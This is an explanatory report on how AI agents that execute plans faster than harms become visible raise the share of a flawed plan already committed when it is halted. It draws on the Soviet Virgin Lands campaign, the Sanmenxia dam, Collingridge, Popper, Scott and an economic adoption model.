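# How Fast AI Agents Carry Out Plans and How Slowly the Harm Shows

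## The question, and how rollout time and harm lag combine

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction between steps. A government or company can give agents much of the work in a large plan, such as drawing up designs, placing orders, scheduling crews and steering machines. If the agents do this well, a plan that would have taken ten years may take two. But a flaw in the plan still takes as long to show, because the soil, rivers, bodies and societies the plan affects don't respond any faster. Salt still needs several seasons to build up in a field, and a new reservoir still needs time to fill with silt.

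The AI agents considered here have no aims of their own and carry out their instructions correctly, but the instructions are flawed and whoever gave them does not know it yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a catalogue of ways in which AI could contribute to catastrophe, allows for this case as well as the more familiar one of a system that departs from its orders. It points out that an unsafe course of action does not become safe because a system follows it consistently. It also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 on agents that carry out longer sequences of action with less oversight. As oversight decreases, it matters more where in the sequence a person gets to check. Human bureaucracies have carried out flawed plans just as faithfully, including plans to plow steppe and to build a dam on the Yellow River.

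Suppose an agriculture ministry orders an irrigation scheme for 1,000 villages, and its engineers have underestimated how much salt the water will leave in the soil. The ministry is the *principal*, the person or body whose instructions someone else carries out. The *executor* is whoever carries them out, such as a provincial administration or a set of AI agents. The *rollout time*, T, is the time between connecting the first village and connecting the last.

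In the first village, the salt builds up for three years without hurting the harvest. This period, while the damage is still developing, is the *latency*. In the fourth year yields fall, and the farmers blame the weather. The time between the damage occurring and someone recognising it is the *detection time*, here one year. Latency and detection time add up to the *harm lag*, L, which is four years here. The ministry then takes another year to commission soil tests, argue over them and order a stop. That year is the *response time*, R.

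A halt does not repair anything by itself. *Reversibility* is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo a step. Closing a canal gate takes an afternoon, while washing the salt out of a field may take years. Shui (1998), in *A Profile of Dams in China*, quotes China's premier Zhou Enlai as saying in 1966 that people can remedy some mistakes in a day or a year, but mistakes in water conservancy and forestry last for years.

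### The committed share

How much of the scheme has been carried out when the order to halt comes? The arithmetic below, which is not from a published source, assumes that the executor works at constant speed and obeys the halt at once, and that every village has the same harm lag.

At constant speed the executor connects 1,000/T villages a year. The damage in the first village comes to notice after L years, and the work continues for another R years, since nobody has yet told the executor to stop. By then it has worked for L + R years and connected 1,000 × (L + R)/T villages, or all 1,000 if it finished sooner. Dividing by the size of the plan gives the *committed share*, the part of the plan that the executor has already carried out at the halt:

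$$\text{committed share} = \min\left(1, \frac{L+R}{T}\right)$$

With L at four years and R at one, a ten-year rollout has reached 500 villages at the halt, a committed share of 50%. If the same rollout takes two years, the executor connects the last village two years before anyone notices the salt in the first. The committed share is then 100%, and the order to stop prevents no connections.

| Rollout time T | Villages connected when the ministry notices (year 4) | Villages connected at the halt (year 5) | Committed share |
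|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 200 | 250 | 25% |
| 10 years | 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 5 years | 800 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

Shortening the rollout from ten years to five doubles the committed share, but shortening it further to one year adds nothing, because the five-year rollout was already complete on the day of the halt. Faster execution raises the committed share only while T exceeds L + R. For a harm that takes thirty years to come out, most plans were already fully committed at human speed, so an AI executor cannot raise the share. For a harm that comes out and brings a halt within ten weeks, even a two-year rollout is about a tenth done. Faster execution does its extra damage between these extremes, where the old rollout time was longer than L + R and the new one falls towards or below it.

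For some plans, a quicker response can prevent part of the harm. In the five-year rollout, the ministry notices the salt when 800 villages are connected, so halting that day would spare the other 200. If T is less than L, the rollout finishes before the harm shows, so even an immediate halt would spare no villages.

The committed share also doesn't measure when the damage arrives. Harvests fail in about 200 more villages each year in the five-year rollout, but in all 1,000 within twelve months in the one-year rollout. A province with grain reserves for 200 villages may then have none for the rest. Compressing an already committed plan can therefore make the harm harder to bear, even though the number of ruined fields stays the same.

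The formula depends only on the ratio of L + R to T, and systems theorists have long treated delay as relative in this way. The summary of Donella Meadows's work in *Leverage Points* describes delays as lengths of time relative to rates of change in the system. She thought delays were often hard to change, and saw more leverage in slowing a system down than in trying to eliminate its delays.

The assumptions are crude, most obviously the assumption of constant speed. Dam builders in China moved 800 million cubic metres of earth between 1949 and 1959, including 580 million in 1958 alone, according to Shui, though one of the campaign's own officials later admitted that some of its figures were exaggerated. For a rollout that surges like this, (L + R)/T should be replaced with the share of the work completed after L + R years under the actual schedule. An early surge raises that share, and a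 cautious first stage lowers it. The lag also varies between fields, since the saltiest would fail first. Some harms occur at random or only after a trigger such as a flood, in which case the first harm may appear sooner if use is wider.

### Many plans within one lag

The table goes flat because a single plan cannot be more than 100% committed. An executor that moves straight on to the next plan has no such ceiling. Suppose that as soon as it finishes one province, it begins another of the same size with the same design. In the five years before the halt, an executor that needs five years per province completes one, an executor that needs two years completes two and half of a third, and an executor that needs one year completes five. Working without a break at v villages a year, an executor commits v × (L + R) villages, so the total rises in proportion to speed for as long as the principal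 has plans to give. Cutting the time per province from five years to one therefore multiplies the number of flawed villages by five, even though it made no difference to the committed share of a single province.

The extra plans add avoidable harm only if the results of the first would have changed the later ones. If five provinces use the same flawed canal design, results from the first could have prevented the harm in the other four. But an irrigation scheme's results reveal little about a new tax form, so a principal would gain nothing by waiting for the scheme's salt readings before issuing the form.

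China's dam campaign gives a sense of the timescales. Work on Sanmenxia, a dam on the Yellow River in Henan Province, began on 13 April 1957. Shang (1998), in *A Lamentation for the Yellow River*, dates the first storage of water, and the silting that came with it, to September 1960. He writes that the reservoir was waterlogging the farmland around it when the first turbine started in February 1962, nearly five years after work began. In 1958 alone, Henan built more than 110 dams, and by 1966 half of them had collapsed, according to Shui. Their builders could not have learned from Sanmenxia's reservoir, which did not begin to fill until 1960.

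The count is the number of plans that fit into one lag, and those plans did not necessarily share one flaw. A collapsing dam and a silting reservoir are different failures, so a county work team could have learned little about the strength of its own dam from Sanmenxia's silt. The main stem of the Yellow River is more like the five provinces with one design. Soviet experts had proposed a staircase of 46 dams there, according to San José State University, so a misjudgement about the river's silt could have affected many of them.

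In 1958 the water ministry set up a campaign office. Its deputy director, Liu Derun, recalled that its daily work was telephoning the provinces to ask how many projects they were building, how many people were at work and how much earth they had moved. These figures all described the rollout, and nobody at the centre was asking about harm. AI agents could easily report their progress every hour, but this would not shorten the detection time unless someone also measured the harm, which in this campaign would have meant testing the soil.

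### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described why a technology's harms are difficult to avoid. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that, on his account, people must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects and be able to change it to avoid them. Early on they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car, whose design and use were easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Change had become very hard by the time everyone could see these effects decades later.

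Part of the reason is that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, stresses the political constituencies that gather around a technology and want it to continue. Either mechanism would make R in the formula depend on T. A ministry that finds the salt when 400 villages are connected has to persuade the canal users in those villages and the contractors who serve them. With all 1,000 connected, it has more people to persuade, which will probably take longer. The extra time may no longer affect the first province, but it delays the halt in the next.

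Croy argued that reliable prediction comes in degrees, and that many if not most technologies fall between the extremes of ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, with some effects foreseeable and some room left to change course. A rollout shorter than the harm lag narrows this middle ground, because the principal can't learn about the harm from the plan's own first steps and has to rely on forecasts and evidence from elsewhere. Such forecasts and evidence can be good. Shang reports that in 1957, three years before any silt had built up at Sanmenxia, the hydrologist Huang Wanli told a symposium that the dam needed gates at its base to flush silt out.

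Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake in such a decision is quick and cheap to discover, does little damage in the meantime, and is cheap to put right. In this report's terms, the decision has a short harm lag and high reversibility. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he took as signs that a decision would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

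Long lead times are on that list, which counts in favour of a fast executor. Nearly five years passed between the first work at Sanmenxia and the first turbine, and almost three and a half of those went by before the reservoir stored any water. An executor that built the dam in one year would have brought the bad news forward by more than two years. But if it built all 46 dams faster, less of the plan would be left to change when the evidence arrived.

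Making a plan easy to correct also means giving up other things, and Croy's main complaint was that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much to give up. Mistakes may be trivial or rare, and when time is short a less flexible course can be just as reasonable. The committed share has the same gap, because it measures only how much of a flawed plan is in place at the halt, not how likely the plan is to be flawed, how bad the flaw is, or how much harm 1,000 villages suffer while they wait for water.

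For the same reason, a change that outruns the response to it is not yet proof of danger. Sienicki and Sienicki write down the comparison for AI development itself. They let τ_AI stand for the typical interval between consequential capability changes reaching deployment, and τ_response for the time that people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. The mismatch is then

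$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

They say this inequality does not imply a widening gap between capability and control. They define the gap as capability minus control, so it widens only when capability grows faster than control on a common scale, and they concede that neither has an agreed measure. The gap may not widen if existing restrictions already cover a change, if deployment waits until new ones are ready, or if the individual changes are small.

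Much the same holds when T is shorter than L + R. A sound irrigation scheme that agents finish in two years is also fully committed, and it brings water to 1,000 villages. Even a flawed scheme may do little harm if its design already includes drains that carry off more salt than the engineers expected, or if the ministry connects fifty villages and waits for the soil readings. The agents also may not shorten T by much. Sienicki and Sienicki note that finishing one task faster does not necessarily shorten a whole development cycle while hardware production, experiments and organisational decisions hold it up. Similarly, an irrigation office still has to wait for pipes even if it drafts its plans in a day.

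## The plowed steppe and the silted dam: what was done before the damage showed

In 1953 the Soviet Union harvested less grain than it had in 1940, and its leaders disagreed about how to grow more. Nikita Khrushchev, First Secretary of the Communist Party, wanted to sow wheat on the dry grassland of northern Kazakhstan and southern Siberia, most of which nobody had plowed before. Georgy Malenkov, who chaired the Council of Ministers, preferred to open up only 20 million hectares and spend more on raising yields. Khrushchev prevailed, and the Virgin Lands campaign began in the spring of 1954. Within six years farmers had plowed about 42 million hectares, most of it in the first two years. The damage took much longer to appear over most of the area.

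### How fast the plowing went

Estimates of the land plowed in 1954, the campaign's first year, range from 11 million hectares (Prishchepov, Petrick and colleagues, *Sixty years of the Virgin Lands Campaign in Russia and Kazakhstan*) to 13 million (Burke, *Virgin Lands*) and 19 million (Siegelbaum, *Virgin Lands Campaign*). They may differ partly because the counts stopped at different dates. Watkins, in *The Virgin Lands Program in the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev*, reports 33.5 million acres (13.6 million hectares) by August 1954, with the whole autumn left for more plowing.

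The totals by the end of 1955 are closer. Prishchepov and colleagues give 30 million hectares, and Siegelbaum gives 33 million. Adding the 5.6 million and 3 million hectares that Prishchepov and colleagues give for the next two years brings Siegelbaum's total to 41.6 million, which fits Burke's figure of up to 42 million by 1960.

| Year | Newly plowed (million ha) | Running total (million ha) | Weather and grain in the new lands |
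|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 11–19 | 11–19 | Good crop, part of it left to rot |
| 1955 | 14–19 | 30–33 | Drought |
| 1956 | 5.6 | 36–39 | Record harvest |
| 1957 | 3 | 39–42 | Drought |

The harvests gave the leadership little reason to slow down. In the first year the country gained an extra 14.7 million tonnes of grain, even though farms lacked the machines and storage for the whole crop. Drought then cut the 1955 output of the new lands by 20% in Russia and 35% in Kazakhstan, according to Burke. But the old grain regions in the west had a very good year, so the national total was still 30% above the pre-campaign average. In 1956 the new regions supplied more than half of a record 125 million tonnes, and the national harvest of 1958 set another record.

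For at least five years, anyone who judged the campaign by its grain would have called it a success. The new lands never again matched their 1956 harvest under Khrushchev, despite the extra plowing. But their harvests varied so much with rainfall that a slow decline in the soil would have been hard to detect.

### How plowing turned soil into dust

On unplowed steppe, roots bind the soil into crumbs, and grass and dead stems shield it from the wind. In the virgin lands, crews plowed with moldboards, curved plates that turn each slice of earth over and bury whatever was growing on it. They then broke up the slices with discs and toothed harrows and sowed with disc seeders. These were the methods of European Russia, which has more rain.

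Stubble, the cut stalks left after harvest, holds snow on a field. Without it, the winter wind blew the snow off the bare fields, so less meltwater soaked in and the soil was dry at the start of spring. Repeated harrowing ground the dry crumbs into particles light enough for the wind to lift. The strongest winds came in winter and just after the snow had gone, when no crop covered the ground. In a drought, the crop stayed thin even later in the season. When the wind dropped, the dust smothered plants on other fields and lay loose where the next storm could lift it again.

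How soon the damage showed depended on the soil. *Activities of the All-Union Research Institute of Grain Farming* (Mussagaliyeva and Mussabekova, 2020) draws on the papers of Alexander Baraev, who directed that institute in northern Kazakhstan. Baraev wrote that the light soils of Pavlodar province and other areas began to blow in the first year of large-scale plowing. On the heavier black and chestnut soils, wind erosion did serious damage over large areas only from the early 1960s, six years or more after the plowing began, once tillage had destroyed the soils' natural structure.

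### From the first dust to new tools

Between 1955 and 1960, wind erosion damaged an average of 187,500 hectares of crops a year on the light soils of Pavlodar province. In February 1958 scientists held the first all-Union conference on wind erosion and asked Baraev's institute for a research programme. In 1959 a farming journal in Omsk published an article on dust storms in the Altai steppe. According to Watkins, the general public learned of the problem from the storms of 1960 and 1962.

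In Pavlodar, erosion affected more than 700,000 hectares of plowland in 1961 and about 1.5 million in the spring of 1962. Of the 1.5 million hectares, wind damaged the soil on 275,000 and the spring crops on 40,000. The earlier average counted damaged crops, so it cannot be compared with the totals for affected plowland. The growth in those totals from 1961 to 1962 is a better sign that the problem was spreading.

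Kazakhstan's 1963 harvest was about 0.3 tonnes of grain per hectare, and the Soviet Union bought around 10 million tonnes abroad. That December, Khrushchev told the Central Committee that the money spent on new land would have done more good if spent on fertilizer for the old fields. His colleagues removed him from office the following year.

The remedy was to stop turning the soil over. Baraev's institute developed a system in which a flat blade, drawn below the surface, loosened the ground and left the stubble standing. Special seeders then sowed through the stubble. The government founded the institute only in October 1956, when crews had already plowed at least 30 million hectares. It ordered factories to make the new implements at the end of 1963, farms began to receive them in 1966, and severe erosion returned in the winter and spring of 1969. By 1977 Kazakhstan's farms were sowing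 20 million of their 25 million hectares of grain with stubble seeders.

Mussagaliyeva and Mussabekova report that yields rose from 0.59 tonnes per hectare in 1965 to 2.1 tonnes in 1978. That comparison overstates the new system's benefit, because 1965 was a very bad year for the virgin lands, the worst ever by Burke's account. Their ten-year average for spring wheat is a better measure. It was 0.48 tonnes per hectare higher on fields worked with the flat blade than on fields plowed with a moldboard in autumn. The soil did not recover everywhere. Prishchepov and colleagues cite an estimate that wind erosion damaged around 7 million of the 40 million hectares of arable land in the campaign's Russian areas, and say that farmers in the affected places still get extremely low yields.

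### The dam at Sanmenxia

When China built the Sanmenxia Dam on the Yellow River between 1957 and 1960, everybody involved knew that sediment would be a problem. The river had carried an average of 1.57 billion tonnes of it past the site each year. Shang recounts that Soviet engineers delivered a design in 1954 for a reservoir of 36 billion cubic metres, which they expected to fill with silt within 25 to 30 years. Planners hoped to gain more time by planting trees and holding soil in place upstream. The Chinese members of the joint expert group predicted that this work would halve the incoming sediment by 1967, while the Soviet members predicted a cut of 20%. Song Lianzeng, an engineer at the site, recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *'China's sorrow' turning to joy* that the Soviet advisers had assured him the dam would be good for at least 50 years. He may have been thinking of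 the revised design of 1956, which raised the water level and enlarged the reservoir.

A river keeps silt suspended as long as it flows fast enough. When it enters a reservoir, it slows and the grains sink, the coarser ones first and the finest nearest the dam. Kondolf et al. (2014) explain that this reduces the reservoir's storage and deprives the river below of the sediment that maintains its channel. The designers of the Sanmenxia dam wanted the second effect because they hoped clear water would stop the riverbed from rising on the plain downstream.

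The deposit spreads upstream beyond the reservoir. Silt at the upper end raises the bed of the incoming river, which makes the slope just above it gentler, so the water slows there and drops its silt farther up. At Sanmenxia, the critical spot is Tongguan, 113.5 kilometres above the dam, where the valley narrows from more than ten kilometres wide to less than one. The Wei River joins the Yellow River immediately upstream. When the bed at Tongguan rises, the Wei's slope becomes gentler, so it silts up and floods more easily. The Wei valley contains Xi'an, the capital of Shaanxi Province.

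*Case Study* (Wu, Wang and Xia, 2007) gives the volume of silt between Tongguan and the dam for each year, along with the water level at Tongguan at a flow of 1,000 cubic metres per second, a proxy for the height of the riverbed.

| End of flood season | Silt below Tongguan (billion m³) | Level at Tongguan (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.41 | 323.4 |
| 1961 | 1.43 | 329.1 |
| 1962 | 1.99 | 325.1 |
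| 1963 | 2.46 | 325.8 |
| 1964 | 3.72 | 328.1 |
| 1969 | 3.17 | 328.7 |
| 1973 | 2.80 | 326.6 |
| 1985 | 2.91 | 326.6 |
| 2001 | 3.15 | 328.2 |

The 1961 level probably overstates the height of the bed, because the full reservoir was backing water up to Tongguan. Even so, in the first eighteen months, to March 1962, the level at Tongguan rose by 4.5 metres and deposits reached a point on the lower Wei about 187 kilometres above the dam. By 1964 the silt below Tongguan alone equalled almost two fifths of the reservoir's capacity of 9.75 billion cubic metres at flood-control level.

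In March 1962 the operators stopped storing water and began to hold back only floods. The average water level at the dam fell from 328 metres in 1961 to 315 in 1962 and 310 in 1963, which supports the 1962 date over Song's date of 1963 for the decision to release the water. Silt kept building up, and its volume below Tongguan nearly doubled between 1962 and 1964. The dam's outlets could not pass a large flood, so in a wet year water pooled behind the dam even when the operators did not want it to. The river brought 2.42 billion tonnes of sediment in 1964, the most in any year between 1960 and 2001.

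Shang puts the deposit at about five billion tons by the third year of operation, with its upper end only 30 kilometres from Xi'an. The weight looks too high for that date. By Wu and colleagues' measurements, the river carried only about 3.3 billion tonnes of sediment past Tongguan in 1961–63, and the total did not pass five billion until 1964.

*Sedimentation problems and management strategies of Sanmenxia Reservoir, Yellow River, China* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2005) attributes the rebuilding of the dam to the alarming loss of storage and the rapid spread of silt upstream. Between 1965 and 1973 engineers dug two tunnels through the cliff and opened holes low in the dam, doubling the rate at which it could release water. They also had to install smaller turbines that could run on a lower drop. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the rebuilt dam generated 250,000 kilowatts instead of the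 planned 1.2 million and stored 1.6 billion cubic metres instead of 35.4 billion. Since 1974 the operators have stored the fairly clear water of the dry months and lowered the reservoir in the flood season to flush the silt through. The reservoir's volume has stayed near 3 billion cubic metres since then.

### Why the riverbed answers late

Wu and colleagues found that the riverbed at Tongguan responds to changes in the reservoir about two years late. The volume of silt below Tongguan shrank from 1967 to 1973, grew from 1974 to 1977 and shrank again from 1978 to 1981. The level at Tongguan fell from 1969 to 1975, rose from 1976 to 1979 and fell again from 1980 to 1983. Wu and colleagues also matched each year's level with the silt volume of earlier years. The volume from two years before fit best, accounting for 78% of the variation in the level, compared with 65% for the same year's volume.

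The cause is the slope of the bed, which adjusts from one end to the other. When silt began to collect again near the dam in 1974, the upper part of the channel was still eroding from the years before, and it didn't stop for two more years. The amount of silt in the reservoir depended on how operators had run the dam over the previous three to four years as well as the current one. When the operators adopted a new plan in the 2000s to lower the bed, they allowed five years to test it, because the sediment would need at least that long to settle into a new balance.

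This two-year delay matters more for fixing the silting than for noticing it. An operator who changes the water level at the dam has to wait about two years before the riverbed at Tongguan changes direction, and may see it move the wrong way in the meantime. The delay is separate from the time the dam's harm took to show. The first silting was evident at once, and in the data from 1961 to 1968 silt volume has no clear relation to the level at Tongguan, because much of the early silt settled on the wide valley floor instead of in the channel.

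After 1986 the bed at Tongguan rose again, this time mainly because the river's flow was shrinking. Wu and Xia (2005), in *Environmental Assessment and Sedimentation Management of Sanmenxia Reservoir*, trace the decline to excessive development of the basin's water. Wu and colleagues estimate that the dam had raised the bed by 3.8 metres, and that halving the flow, from 40 to 20 billion cubic metres a year, adds about 1.4 metres. In 2003 severe floods struck five million people along the Wei. Haggart and Mu (2003), in *Dam designer calls for silt-plagued Sanmenxia to be shut down*, report that Zhang Guangdou, who had helped design the dam, then called it a mistake and asked the authorities to stop storing water. The floods came 43 years after the dam first stored water, but only part of that time counts as lag, since much of the later rise had a cause that did not exist in 1960.

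### What a faster executor would have changed

The committed share on the steppe depends on which warning might have stopped the campaign. If the first season's dust in Pavlodar had stopped it at the end of 1954, the share would have been between 26% and 45% of the eventual 42 million hectares. If the erosion conference of February 1958 had stopped it, the share would have been at least 92%. By the storms of 1960, it was practically 100%.

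Faster plowing would have made little difference, because tractors had already plowed 70 to 80 percent of the land by the end of 1955, years before the heavier soils began to blow. If AI agents had organised all the plowing in one year, the harm or benefit would have depended on whether anyone in Moscow was ready to stop after a single season, and there is no sign that anyone was.

Counting hectares also makes the plan look more final than it was. Most of the harm came from turning the soil over again every year, and each season farms could decide to use different tools on land they had already plowed. The response was slow because the farms needed implements that no factory was making in quantity. Converting most of Kazakhstan's grain land took over a decade from the storms of 1962.

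The dam differs from the steppe because it had no first few units to learn from, and the silt could not show until the work was nearly complete. Building that one dam faster would not have changed the share of it committed before the silt showed, which was already 100%. Faster building would have affected how many dams of the same kind were committed by then.

Suppose a single crew builds one such dam after another. Each takes b years, and s years pass between the first storage of water and the order to change course. The order arrives after b + s years, by which time the crew has built

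$$\frac{b+s}{b} = 1 + \frac{s}{b}$$

dams. This arithmetic is not from a published source either. At Sanmenxia b was about 3.4 years and s about 1.5, which gives 1.4 dams. A crew that needed one year per dam would have built 2.5, and one that needed three months would have built seven. The number rises more slowly than the crew's speed, because a faster first dam also brings the silt forward. Ten crews working side by side would multiply each figure by ten, and all ten of their first dams would share the flaw.

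### Was the lag to blame?

People knew of the danger beforehand in both cases, which weakens the claim that slow evidence caused the harm. More than 70 experts discussed Sanmenxia at a symposium in June 1957. Shang counts twelve open opponents of the official proposal, while Haggart and Mu write that the hydrologist Huang Wanli was alone in arguing against the dam. Both accounts can be right, because other opponents wanted a different dam. Wen Shanzhang, a young engineer, proposed a lower dam that would let floods and silt through and displace fewer than 150,000 people instead of several hundred thousand.

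The approved design included twelve of the silt outlets that Huang had called for, but the builders sealed them with reinforced concrete on the advice of Soviet experts. By 1967 engineers had reopened all twelve, at a cost of 10 million yuan each. The builders could have avoided that expense without any delay by leaving the outlets open.

The silt arrived no faster than the designers had expected. They had allowed 25 to 30 years for it to fill 36 billion cubic metres, or 1.2 to 1.4 billion a year. According to figures that Shang cites, the reservoir trapped about 1.5 billion cubic metres in its first eighteen months, or roughly 1 billion a year. The planners misjudged where the silt would go and what it would do there. Zhang Shouyin, an engineer from Shaanxi, warned the symposium that silt could bring floods to Xi'an, but he thought the danger began with a normal water level above 350 metres.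 The finished dam had a maximum level of 340 metres, and deposits still moved towards the city. So the forecasters predicted the kind of harm well but its size poorly, and only observing the river could show how large it would be.

For the steppe, too, there was plenty of evidence from elsewhere. Larionov, Skidmore and Kiryukhina report in *Wind Erosion in Russia* that dust storms became more frequent in southern Russia as farmers plowed more of the dry steppe there in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Canada's prairies had suffered severe wind erosion in the 1930s, and farmers there had responded with tillage that left the stubble in place. Watkins mentions recommendations to plow the virgin lands without moldboards, but doesn't date them. The authorities largely ignored this advice because they would have had to make special plows. Baraev later wrote that the old methods were obviously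 unsuitable from the first days, though he was judging methods that his own had replaced.

The harvest failure of 1963 may have been caused more by a later decision than by the plowing of the 1950s. One historical study blames Khrushchev's campaign to change the crop pattern, which drastically cut the area of clean fallow, land left unsown and free of weeds for a season so that it stores moisture for the next crop. The study argues that the 1963 drought was not especially severe and became a disaster because the farms had too little fallow to store moisture. Prishchepov and colleagues describe the drought as extreme and note that it also hit Ukraine, the Volga and the Black Earth region. A shortage of fallow in the virgin lands cannot explain the losses in those regions, but it could well explain part of Kazakhstan's. If so, that part of the harm followed its cause within a few years, and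 slower plowing in 1954 would not have prevented it.

Both cases are easier to judge in hindsight. People remember Huang because he was right, but every large project has opponents whom later events prove wrong. The plans themselves are also defensible. Song thought the dam worth building for its flood control, irrigation and power. Burke judges the virgin lands much more of a success than a failure, whereas Prishchepov and colleagues think Malenkov's 20 million hectares would probably have been the better choice. The State Council could measure the silt by March 1962, but to follow Huang in 1957 it would have had to rank his judgement above that of some fifty or sixty other specialists.

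## The case for holding rollout to the pace of the evidence

A government that can't tell beforehand which of its engineers is right can still divide a plan into stages, so that evidence arrives before most of the work is done. On this view, an executor may work at full speed within a stage, but the principal doesn't order the next stage until it has seen the results of the last one.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason for this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944). He preferred piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time and watch what happens, to utopian engineering, in which they rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. If a reformer changes only the grain price and harvests then fall, he has a fair idea of the cause. If he changes prices, land ownership and farming methods in the same year, he can't tell which change caused the fall, so he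 doesn't know what to undo.

Popper thought that parts of social life recur often enough for people to form hypotheses about them. According to an article in Dialektika, he regarded piecemeal reforms as tests of such hypotheses. He didn't expect forecasting to make the tests unnecessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises his argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will only discover later.

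The failed Soviet harvest of 1963 fits his point about causes. Khrushchev had plowed the steppe, changed the crops and cut the fallow within ten years, and historians still disagree about why the harvest failed.

The political scientist James C. Scott gave similar advice in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), his study of large government schemes that went wrong. He wrote that planners should presume they cannot know the consequences of what they do, and should "take a small step, stand back, observe, and then plan the next small move". Working Library's *Take small steps* reproduces the passage. To illustrate the advantage of smallness, Scott borrowed the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's observation that a mouse can walk away from a fall down a deep mineshaft that would kill a man. Scott also told planners to favor steps they can reverse. He said he was not making a blanket case against planning.

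### What speed does to a small step

AI agents can take Scott's step in days and plan the next one in hours, but observing the results still takes years. Suppose agents connect about ten villages a week to the irrigation scheme. Each week's work is small, and the agents could report on it every Friday. But they would connect the last village two years before anyone noticed the salt in the first, so a hundred small steps would amount to one large step.

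Speed also brings back Popper's problem of working out which change caused which result. If the agents introduce a new wheat and a new fertilizer in the same two years as the canals, and yields fall in the fourth year, any of the three could be the cause.

If the ministry followed Scott's advice strictly, connecting fifty villages at a time and waiting four years after each group except the last, the waiting alone would take 76 years. Construction would add ten years at the old speed or two at the new one, so building five times faster would shorten the whole scheme by only 9%.

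A single pause gives most of the protection, though. Suppose the agents connect 50 villages in the first five weeks, the ministry waits four years, and the agents then connect the other 950 at full speed. Engineers call this kind of planned pause a hold point.

| Schedule | Last village connected | Average wait for water | Villages connected when the ministry notices the salt (year 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
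| Ten years, no pause | Year 10 | 5.0 years | 400 |
| Two years, no pause | Year 2 | 1.0 year | 1,000 |
| Fifty villages, a four-year pause, then the rest | Year 6 | 4.8 years | 50 |

The best argument for this view is that the paused rollout brings water slightly sooner on average than the old ten-year one, and has connected only an eighth as many villages when the salt is noticed. The executor builds fast enough to make up the time the pause takes. At the old speed, a pause that long would have delayed the last connection from year 10 to year 14.

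The pause only helps if any harm would show in the first fifty villages before it ends. On the steppe, the light soils of Pavlodar began to erode in the wind in the first year, while the heavier soils lasted six years or more. A trial on heavy soil with a four-year pause would have found nothing wrong. A ministry that wants early warning should therefore start with the fields it expects to fail first, though local officials would probably rather show off their best land.

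### How long a planner should wait

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, the economy has many sectors that all start with an old technology, and a planner can switch any of them to a new one whose productivity grows faster. With some probability there is a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, and some of the sectors that have switched by then can't go back. The planner can switch a sector instantly at any time, so any delay is deliberate, which makes the model a good match for a very fast executor.

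Let μ be the planner's belief, at a given moment, that a disaster will come. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so the average time to its arrival is 1/λ years. While nothing happens, Bayes' rule lowers the belief:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

The belief falls faster when λ is large, because a disaster would then probably have happened by now. It hardly moves when μ is close to 0 or 1, because a planner who is almost certain learns little from another year without a disaster. In this model, the planner learns only by waiting, and the scale of use makes no difference to the evidence.

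The planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} - \frac{(\alpha-\delta)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, which grow at the rates g_O and g_N. The factor α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, so the left side is the extra output the sector gains by switching now and loses by waiting.

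The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. The product μλ is the chance per year that a disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses. The sector could have gone back to producing Q_O, which grows over time, and dividing by ρ − g_O gives the present value of that output, where ρ is the planner's discount rate. Instead it gets the new technology's output minus damage of δQ_N. In the paper's main case, the damage is at least as large as the output, so being stuck is no better than producing nothing.

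In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuses as well. They assume that the disaster's expected arrival time is 20 years, that half of the adopting sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and that damage ranges across sectors from one to five times output. The old and new technologies start out equally good, but the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6% or 3.8%. The discount rate is 4%.

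Full adoption then takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. They plot the paths as curves. Solving their condition for individual years gives these values, as long as no disaster happens:

| Year | Belief that a disaster will come | Sectors switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
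| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is slow for decades and then speeds up. When the planner's belief falls from 4% to 2%, the planner can accept roughly twice as much potential damage for the same gain, so the more dangerous sectors switch in quick succession.

The length of the wait depends on the inputs, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows their true values. Reversibility matters most for a plan like the irrigation scheme. If one adopting sector in twenty got stuck instead of one in two, full adoption at the lower growth rate would take about 15 years instead of 43. This supports Scott's advice to favor reversible steps, but it also gives a principal who can undo the work much less reason to go slowly. The assumption that the new technology starts out equal to the old one matters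 less, because full adoption would still take about 35 years if the new one began 22% better.

### Faster improvement, slower adoption

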